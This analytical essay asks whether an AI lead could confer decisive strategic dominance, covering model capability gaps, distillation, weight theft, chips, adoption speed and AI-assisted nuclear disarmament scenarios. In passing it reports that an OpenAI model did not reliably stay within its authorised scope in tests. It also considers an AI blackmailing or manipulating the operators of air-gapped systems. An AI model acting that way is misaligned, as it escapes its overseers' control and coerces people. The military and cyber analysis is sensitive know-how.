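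In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a comparison of two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models four to seven months behind. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. For open models from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

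The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, gives the smallest gap. Its chapter *Technical Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2026) concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". It relies on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI expresses this as a lead of 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If Arena points work like chess ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

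Arena scores therefore show that ordinary users hardly notice the difference. They are much weaker evidence of how the models compare on demanding technical work, and Stanford HAI also reports criticism that developers can tailor their models to Arena voters' preferences.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag range from two to eight months. The lowest comes from benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and ran itself, and the highest from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own estimate lies in between.

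| Who made the estimate | Basis | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's results | benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek | its own technical paper | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | a long simulated attack | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | nine benchmarks in five fields | about 8 months |

The choice of benchmark explains much of the spread. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two that DeepSeek could not have trained on. One tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language, and the other tests abstract reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78% and 79% on these, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and 46%. On three mathematics competitions, both models scored above 90% and were within three percentage points of each other. With both scores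 that high, these tests could not have revealed a large gap.

CAISI's combined score for GPT-5.5 is 460 points higher than its score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and every 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have an over 90% chance.

*How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months would give CAISI's eight, though the agreement may be a coincidence. The private benchmarks may also overstate the gap, because some evaluators run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a model may perform worse there than on its developer's own servers.

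The longer estimates are probably the better guide for the DSA premise. A leader would gain its advantage from difficult work that nobody has done before, which is more like CAISI's unpublished tests than questions every developer can practise on. Later figures are also near the upper end of the estimates. According to Epoch AI's list of its studies, *Open-weight models*, the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

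It is hard to tell whether the gap is growing. AISI found that it narrowed on cyber tasks between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI found that the average lag of open models rose slightly, from three months to four. CFR suggests that the American lead may be widening because American companies use AI to speed up their own development. None of these changes resembles the runaway lead that the dominance doctrine predicts, but that prediction is about a time when AI does most AI research.

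A constant lag in months could also hide a growing gap in capability. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also puts open models 5.7 months behind closed ones, so open models can handle tasks about half as long. If the length doubled every month and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks about 50 times as long as open models could.

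### The first complete simulated attack

One of AISI's simulated attacks is a more concrete example of how long a lead lasts. In The Last Ones, an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in April 2026. A competitor's model, GPT-5.5, had finished it within weeks, by May, so the ability did not depend on a secret that only one company knew. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

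Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed the attack in July, about three months after Mythos Preview. It succeeded in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By then four closed models had completed the attack, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

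Kimi K3 was further behind at writing new attack code. UK AISI and CAISI gave the models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best American models turned about half of the flaws into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none into such attacks.

Three months was therefore long enough for a follower to match the leader's first success but not its reliability. That lag would matter more to a state planning to disable an enemy's forces in one surprise attack, which would need to be almost certain of success, than to a spy who can try repeatedly and may need to succeed only once. The Last Ones is also much easier than such an attack would be, because it has no defenders and nothing happens when the attacker sets off an alarm.

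A model several months behind the best can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The existence of a better model elsewhere would not make those users safer.

### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up with a leader is to learn from what it publishes, or just from the news that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working from limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, several other developers built similar models within months, some with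 several times less computing power.

Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a new model, which Ho supposes might take three months. Leaders also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models, so sharing ideas does not always shrink the gap.

A follower can also train its model on the output of a better one, a method loosely called distillation. The follower sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Ho writes that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

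Distillation works well within limits. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a set of competition math problems. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere, which would help explain why Chinese models look better on public tests than on private ones. Ho tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably less than ten.

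Hiring is a third route, but the leaders probably gain more from it currently. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays roughly $100,000 to $200,000. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. But an experienced person who returns to China can save a company there months of failed experiments by knowing which ideas don't work.

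Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, would close the gap fastest. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study, ranging from bribing an employee to breaking into the data centre. It is also the source of the five security levels that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

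| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | organised crime groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | leading state intelligence services in their routine operations |
| 5 | the same services when the target is a top priority |

A rival state would surely treat a superintelligence project as a top-priority target, so only level five would be adequate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three.

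A thief who takes a model's weights gets only the version that exists on that day. If the leader is improving its AI at ten times today's pace, after one month the stolen model will be as far behind as it would be after ten months at today's pace. But a thief with enough chips can use the stolen model to do its own AI research, which speeds up its progress too. The theft would matter most just after the leader's AI became able to automate research, because it would give the thief the same ability.

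Lastly, better algorithms let a follower get more from its chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, while Ho has estimated a tenfold yearly improvement. Through better algorithms alone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about two years to match the leader's present model at the first rate, or one year at the second. Chinese developers have been about seven months behind on average, so they must also be catching up by other means, or their disadvantage in training their best models must be smaller than the gap in total budgets.

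### The shortage of chips

Computing power is the followers' main weakness. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with fewer chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers. Most importantly, it can run fewer experiments, which use most of the computing power at AI companies. Ho concludes that copying and cleverness probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

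American export controls are meant to preserve this disadvantage by keeping the most advanced chips out of China. Chinese companies can partly get around them by smuggling chips or renting computing power abroad. Ho thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China cannot expand its own chip production quickly. He is less certain about later years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap may be widening.

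AI that automates research would make chips even more important. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival could run about ten times as many automated researchers of the same quality, with as many experiments for each one as the rival's have. Ho expects this to become a substantial advantage within a few years. Similarly, a thief who steals a model but has few chips can run only a few copies of it.

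Chinese models are cheaper to run, which makes up part of the difference. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are list prices, which may not reflect how much computing power each model uses, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far in the attack. But for work that Chinese and American models can both do, a country with fewer chips may not be at a tenfold disadvantage.

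### Systems the leader keeps to itself

A strong reply from someone who believes the DSA premise is that all these measurements describe models that companies sell or give away, and a leader that wanted dominance would do neither. Epoch AI acknowledges that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, so its figures may understate the gap. A leader that kept its best system internal would also deprive followers of outputs to train on and a product to study, and they might not know how far behind they were.

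ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that even perfect secrecy would only roughly double the American lead, to a little over a year. That could be decisive if the leader needed about a year to turn its AI into a working means of dominating other states, but not if it needed three. Perfect secrecy is also unlikely, because rivals could steal the technology or discover it independently even if the leader sold nothing.

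Keeping the best models internal also costs money. AI companies pay for their chips partly by selling access to their models, and a company that stopped selling its best ones could lose customers to a competitor. A government could make up the lost revenue, but that would turn the project into a state programme and probably make its purpose obvious to rivals. Chinese developers can also keep models internal, and if they did so more than American developers, the measured gap would overstate the real one instead of understating it.

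Kokotajlo argues that leaks will stop once AIs replace human researchers. At present, ideas leave a laboratory when researchers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies or present papers at conferences. Copies of an AI model would do none of this if their developer kept them on an isolated network. A project might then need only a few trusted people.

But this change would also make theft more valuable. A thief who took the weights of an automated researcher would get the equivalent of a whole research staff, with everything it had learned in training, rather than the one idea in a document stolen from today's laboratories. Kokotajlo's argument therefore works only if the leader reaches something like the fifth security level before its AI takes over the research. Even then, a rival could still make the same discoveries on its own.

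Companies can hold back their most capable systems, as some events in 2026 show. In September 2026, OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations first access to GPT-6 Astra, then released a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model.

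This is only partial evidence for the secrecy reply. OpenAI held its models back mainly for safety reasons, and it announced them publicly. Competitors who read that an unreleased model can write hundreds of mathematics papers learn that such a model is possible, which by itself encourages them to try to build one. Ordinary paying customers were also due to get Astra within days of the first organisations, and a delay of days would not help a leader that wants to dominate. Even the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence about whether a company could hide a much more powerful system for a year.

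Government testers can see a little more of what models can do than customers can. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, they switched off the safeguards on the American models they compared it with, so the results include hacking abilities that safeguards block in the public versions. The results don't cover models that a developer has shown to nobody outside the company.

### How quickly people put AI to use

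Even a leader with a secret and far better model would have to put it to use, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most of the delay occurs there. Researchers first improve AI methods, companies then build products with them, people start using the products, and organisations finally change how they work to get the full benefit. Very fast progress at the first stage need not speed up the last, which depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

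Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons for slow AI adoption. Where mistakes are costly, users have to be sure that a system is reliable, and good test results are not enough. A tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients did well in its developer's own tests, but missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers examined it in use. Some knowledge comes only from real-world use, so developers of self-driving cars had to collect it slowly on real roads while keeping accidents rare. And people who have adopted a technology may not use it much. In an August 2024 survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

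Recent figures for businesses fit this account fairly well. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to Census Bureau data discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach 50%. Over the same eight months, AI models went from never having completed AISI's 32-step attack to completing it in most attempts.

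Other surveys give much higher figures. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts adoption by organisations at 88%. The Census Bureau counts a small shop and a large bank as one firm each, and most American firms are small. A survey that reaches mainly large organisations will find more users, particularly if it counts any use at all. Neither percentage measures how much of an organisation's work AI does.

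McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is expected on Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because companies have begun to use the technology but have not yet reorganised around it.

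The profit figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. A company can produce more with AI and earn no more, if competition forces it to lower its prices or if the AI costs as much as it saves. McKinsey also asked whether AI had affected profit, so its figure would stay at 37% even if the effect had doubled at every company that already had one.

### A government in a hurry

These surveys cover firms that adopt AI when they expect to profit from it, in peacetime and under ordinary laws. A government that feared permanent subjection could order its armed forces and their suppliers to use AI, pay for the disruption, and suspend regulations that slowed adoption. The American adoption rate is therefore a poor estimate of how fast such a government could move. It might be closer to a lower limit, though large organisations can adopt technology badly when governments force them to, and ordering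 them to use a system does not make it reliable.

How much adoption matters also depends on the path to dominance. An intelligence explosion needs almost no adoption outside the AI companies, because they are the ones using the AI. A cyberattack needs only a small group of operators, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to it mainly because the attackers could not be sure that their tools would work against real defences. Surveys of how many firms use AI are therefore nearly irrelevant to both paths.

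The speed of adoption matters much more to a leader that needs to mass-produce weapons or wants to outgrow the rest of the world. Such a leader would have to put AI to work in mines, factories and transport, where most work is physical. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks in one software simulation but at only 12% of real household tasks. Factories are more orderly than homes, and better AI may close much of this gap, but robots are still far from able to replace most physical workers.

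The follower would face the same delays, but only the leader has to act before its rival catches up. If both countries needed five years to spread a new kind of AI through their industries, and the follower got it seven months late, the leader would still be at an early stage of adoption when the follower began. The follower might even finish first if it adopted the technology faster. China, for example, was operating robotaxis on a large scale even though its best general AI models were months behind. Its Apollo Go service completed 11 million fully driverless rides in 2025, and Waymo in the United States reached about 450,000 trips a week.

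## Technical analysis: could AI disarm a nuclear power

If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", according to a commentary from the research institute LawAI.

In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to remove a rival's nuclear deterrent. The attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could build missile defences that would stop whatever the rival launched in return. Or it could disable nuclear command and control, so that the rival's leaders could not order a launch or their crews never received the order. An attacker could also combine these methods, since a first strike that misses a few missiles may be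 enough if defences can stop the rest.

### China's nuclear forces

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, by the estimate of Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. The United States has roughly 3,700 in its military stockpile and Russia 4,400, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026). Kristensen and his co-authors list China's launchers in a table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, which comes to the following when grouped by how the weapons are based:

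| Basing | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | 343 | 221 |
| Intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers | 132 | 188 |
| Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers | 300 | 100 |
| Submarines | 6, with 12 missiles each | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Produced for missiles not yet in service | – | 19 |

An attacker that could not tell which of China's launchers had nuclear warheads would have to target all of them, including those without. Kristensen and colleagues think China has produced only about half of the warheads it will need for its 320 newest silos, and they assume that a third of its intermediate-range launchers have a nuclear role.

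China also keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen and colleagues tentatively estimate that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. This could make China more vulnerable to an attack without warning, if the attacker knew every storage site and could destroy the underground ones. In a crisis China would presumably load and disperse its missiles, and the attacker would then face roughly everything listed in the table.

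### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Winter-Levy describes the ocean as a search area of tens of millions of square miles that radar can't penetrate, because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic signals. Searchers therefore have to rely on sound, but only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and shipping makes the background louder every year. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other.

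AI could help most by combining signals that are too weak to use separately. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and its movement can leave a faint wake on the surface that satellite radar may detect. A program that compared these traces with sonar from thousands of sensors might recognise a submarine that human analysts would miss. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines large constellations of radar satellites together with satellites that fire laser pulses into the water. He thinks the lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would detect each submarine only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to follow it between detections.

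Today's underwater drones are poorly suited to tracking a rival's submarines. Most can't stay out for long or send messages far without giving themselves away, and watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. Many would have to work close to the rival's coast, where its navy could remove them. The rival could also jam the sensors or confuse them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines tend to stay near home, where their navies could protect them with the same kind of sensor network.

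If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, a country could put its missile submarines in a large lake such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could hunt them. The political scientist James Fearon mentions this simpler answer in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

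Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. He says that even then the United States could not have carried out a splendid first strike.

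He also cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. This forecast is less reassuring to someone who expects an intelligence explosion, though AI may speed up designing the sensors much more than building them and putting them to sea.

### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness. Finding the trucks means recognising patterns in a great many images, which AI already does well. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can read, and that China shows its launchers in public parades, which provides pictures for training AI.

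Better tracking would greatly reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy a mobile missile launcher. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 km/h and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. Thirty minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 km, and covering that circle takes about (30 ÷ 3)² = 100 warheads. Five minutes after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within 5 km, and covering that circle takes about three. If the launcher drives twice as fast, both warhead counts quadruple.

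Launchers mostly keep to roads, which reduces the area the attacker must cover, but the attacker's missiles also take time to arrive. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. Pimpale writes that a missile fired on a flat path from a submarine could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes. On the assumptions above, the attacker would still need about 11 warheads for each launcher, even if it knew exactly where the launcher was at the moment of firing. Using 11 on each of China's 132 intercontinental mobile launchers and two on each of its 343 silos would take about 2,100 warheads, while the United States has roughly 1,800 deployed. If the attacker could track every launcher continuously and correct its missiles in flight, it would need only one warhead for each launcher, and the total would fall to about 820.

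The defender can make tracking harder without advanced technology. Lalwani describes countermeasures from a paper by Thomas MacDonald, such as netting over stretches of road and decoy vehicles that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, a state might also shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage, though this would be very provocative.

Decoys can defeat an attacker by using up its weapons if it treats them all as real, or by causing it to sometimes dismiss a real launcher if it tries to tell them apart. Even if its AI correctly recognises a real launcher 99% of the time, the chance that it recognises all 132 is only 27%.

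Silos don't move, so anyone with satellite pictures knows where they are. Only a nearly direct hit will destroy them, but modern missiles are accurate enough to achieve one. An attacker's main difficulty is hitting the missiles before they launch. Missiles in silos can launch sooner than any others, and a government that sees an attack coming may fire them before it lands, a policy called launch on warning. The attacker would have to strike within minutes or interfere with the rival's warning sensors. AI helps less with this than with finding hidden weapons, except possibly through hacking.

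### The odds of destroying everything

A first strike has to succeed against many targets at once. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the attacks are independent, the chance of destroying all n targets is pⁿ.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each one | Chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
| 12 submarines | 99% | 89% |
| 6 submarines, as China has | 99% | 94% |
| 200 launchers | 99.9% | 82% |
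| 475 launchers, as China has for intercontinental missiles | 99.9% | 62% |

An attacker would have a 73% chance of complete success against the 12 submarines and 200 launchers together, and a 59% chance against China's forces. To be 99% sure of destroying all 475 launchers, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 47,000 attacks.

If two weapons aimed at the same silo each have a 97% chance of destroying it and fail independently, both fail only 0.09% of the time. But the second weapon doesn't help if both would fail for the same reason, such as the attacker having the wrong location for the silo.

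A weakness that the defender's forces share would greatly improve the attacker's odds. Suppose all 12 submarines have the same flaw in their communications, or leave the same kind of wake, so that a method that works against one works against all of them. If that method has a 99% chance of working, the chance of destroying all 12 is also 99%, instead of the 89% it would be if each attack succeeded or failed independently. A defender can reduce this danger by varying its forces, which is one reason the United States keeps missiles in silos, on submarines and on bombers.

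The attacker can have a shared weakness too. If the same AI identifies every launcher, a decoy design that works once may work every time. An attack with a 99% chance of destroying each of 12 submarines will usually miss none and occasionally miss one if failures are independent. If failures are shared, it will destroy all 12 in 99 cases out of 100 and none in the other. The average number of survivors is the same, but a shared failure leaves the attacker facing the whole fleet.

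The attacker doesn't know the true probabilities either. If it believes it can destroy each submarine with 99% reliability but the real figure is 90%, its chance of destroying all 12 is only 28%.

A strike that destroyed 95% of China's 620 warheads would leave 31. Many of China's warheads have an estimated yield of 425 kilotons, about 28 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Winter-Levy reports that experts disagree about how much partial success is worth. Most academics hold that a state gains nothing useful by destroying 90% of a large arsenal, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. US policy has long been to limit the damage an enemy can do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An attacker that expects to lose even two cities does not have a decisive strategic advantage, but a leader in a desperate crisis might still accept the loss.

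### Missile defence

An attacker that could intercept the surviving missiles would not need a perfect first strike. An American defence against a Russian or Chinese attack would have less than 30 minutes to detect the launches, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the existing American system could probably stop a single missile but not a large salvo. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system, costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might block North Korea's intercontinental missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

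The defence has two main opportunities to intercept a missile, and both are difficult. After the rocket has burned out, the warheads coast through space among decoys that imitate their heat and radar signatures. AI might learn to tell them apart by observing a rival's tests, but a rival that knew this could run misleading ones. While the rocket is still burning, the missile is slower and brighter and still carries all its warheads, but this phase lasts only a few minutes, so an interceptor must already be close by. Interceptors in orbit circle the Earth continuously, so at any moment most of them are too far away. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors in space, and many more for a missile with a faster rocket.

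Stopping 30 missiles like the Hwasong-18, launched together from the same area, would take about 48,000 interceptors. Pimpale envisages a system of tens of thousands, which could conceivably stop the missiles that survived a first strike but not a full Chinese attack. It would still need to be extremely reliable. If 31 warheads survived and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each one, it would have only a 4% chance of stopping them all. At 99%, the chance of stopping them all would be 73%. Without a first strike, a defence that stopped 99% of 620 warheads would let through about six. These figures somewhat understate how well the defence would do, because some Chinese missiles can't reach the American mainland.

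A rival can counter missile defence by firing many missiles at once, adding decoys, attacking the interceptors in orbit, or using hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre in flight. It could also attack without missiles. Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect missile defence might smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He also cites Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia began developing partly because of concerns about American missile defence. The leading state might develop defences against these too, but it could never be sure it had found every hidden device.

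### Nuclear command and control

Cutting the link between a government and its nuclear forces looks like the easiest way to disarm it. The attacker doesn't need to find the submarines if nobody can order them to fire. Cutting that link is also the task closest to what AI already does well, since AI's hacking abilities have improved quickly. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to matter, but also the hardest to assess because the relevant networks are secret.

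The American system comprises more than 150 separate systems, including infrared satellites that watch for launches, radars on the ground, and command posts on land and in aircraft. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts. It could do little about bunkers 700 metres underground, which a nuclear weapon may be unable to destroy even if the attacker already knows where they are.

The defender can air-gap its most important computers, which means disconnecting them from all outside networks. Fearon expects states to do this much more thoroughly if the threat grows. Radio messages to submarines can't be isolated this way, but he suggests protecting them with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. He also considers an AI that gets around air-gapping by manipulating or blackmailing the people who operate the computers. He has no good answer to an AI that could control people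 reliably, but thinks nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

Hackers would also need to keep access to the system for a long time without being noticed. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The hackers could not fully test their tools either, because a simulation of the rival's network is only as good as their knowledge of it, and such networks are among a state's most closely guarded.

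Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response. The commander opens it if Britain appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if its leaders were killed. An attacker would have to disable these arrangements as well.

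Fearon and Winter-Levy agree that hacking or destroying command systems would mainly buy time, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches the same conclusion. A delay of minutes or hours could still be valuable, because the attacker would no longer have to destroy everything at once. Pimpale likewise thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a warning system outright but might confuse it or make its operators doubt what they see.

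Air-gapping also becomes harder if a government puts AI into these systems. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* describes AI as increasingly integrated with nuclear command and control. An enemy might then mislead a government with false data, without breaking into its launch systems. In 2026, two Chinese military institutes published an analysis of the danger that AI could amplify false data, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

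### Limits that hold for any intelligence

Someone who believes in strategic monopoly can suppose that superintelligence would find a way around each of these obstacles. Fearon objects that we can't discuss policy if we may imagine any ability at all. He asks instead what no intelligence could do, and means his answer to cover superintelligence as well as AGI.

The laws of physics limit what an AI can detect. It can analyse a signal better than people can, but it can't recover one that never reached the sensor. Nor can anything reliably predict a random choice, such as a general's private coin toss between two plans, before the order goes out. A state can choose at random where its launchers drive, or which submarine sails and when.

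Fearon argues that some events depend on so many small interactions that nobody could collect the information needed to predict them. He compares this with forecasting whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day many months away. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and machines or people could fail at any of them. Air traffic systems are also complex, but their operators run them every day and correct what goes wrong. An attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike and would carry it out only once, against an enemy trying to make it fail. Fearon therefore doesn't see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

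These limits constrain an attacker, but less than they may seem to. Random movement makes a launcher's location hard to predict, but doesn't hide it from a satellite that is tracking it. Complexity makes events far in the future unpredictable, but a strike depends on where the targets are during the next half hour. An attacker can also test many parts of the attack in advance. The US Navy could try new sensors on its own submarines, which are very quiet, and check for months whether they also find Chinese ones. But an attacker couldn't test all the parts together, or know how the rival's crews would behave once the attack began.

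The lack of a full test matters because the consequences of a mistake would be so severe. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it without question, let alone start a nuclear war on that basis. A long record of being right might earn an AI more trust, but finding submarines in peacetime would not show that China had no others, or that it had not saved its best decoys for a war.

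Edward Geist of RAND makes a stronger claim than Fearon. According to Fearon's summary of Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Geist argues from results in theoretical computer science that some of the calculations needed for a splendid first strike may be impossible in practice for any computer, even a quantum one. The difficulty is sensor fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors into a single picture of what is where.

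The number of ways to combine sensor reports into a single picture grows extremely fast with the number of objects. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, ways to decide which reports refer to the same object. With 20 objects there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Decoys and false signals increase the number further, and they cost much less than the computing power needed to examine every possibility.

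That doesn't prove a strike is impossible. Programs rarely need to check every combination, because most are obviously wrong. A problem that is intractable in the worst case can also have good approximate solutions in ordinary cases, and air forces already track many aircraft at once with imperfect methods. Geist's argument is strongest where an approximate answer isn't good enough and an enemy is deliberately creating difficult cases. A disarming strike meets both conditions. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go as far as Geist, but he agrees that the technical problems are very hard.

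Geist also thinks AI may help the side that hides more than the side that searches. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", making military deception more effective. The technology that recognises a launcher in a satellite picture can also help the launcher's owner design a convincing decoy. But the hider may lose this advantage if the searcher has much better AI.

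### When one side's military engineering becomes much cheaper

Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could overcome many of these obstacles. He lists six requirements for a disarming strike: preventing launch on warning, finding and destroying the submarines, finding and destroying the mobile launchers, destroying the silos, stopping the surviving missiles, and overcoming the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks meeting them all is physically possible but too expensive, and that this expense has protected nuclear powers.

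He explains this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, defence is hopeless. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, each dollar spent on defence would cancel ten dollars of missiles.

His example needs a hundredfold fall in the cost of interceptors, but he forecasts that AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The rival could then offset each dollar spent on interceptors with a dollar spent on missiles, and cheap decoys might still put it ahead. If each missile also requires many interceptors, because most of them are on the wrong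 side of the Earth, the cost ratio is much worse for the defence.

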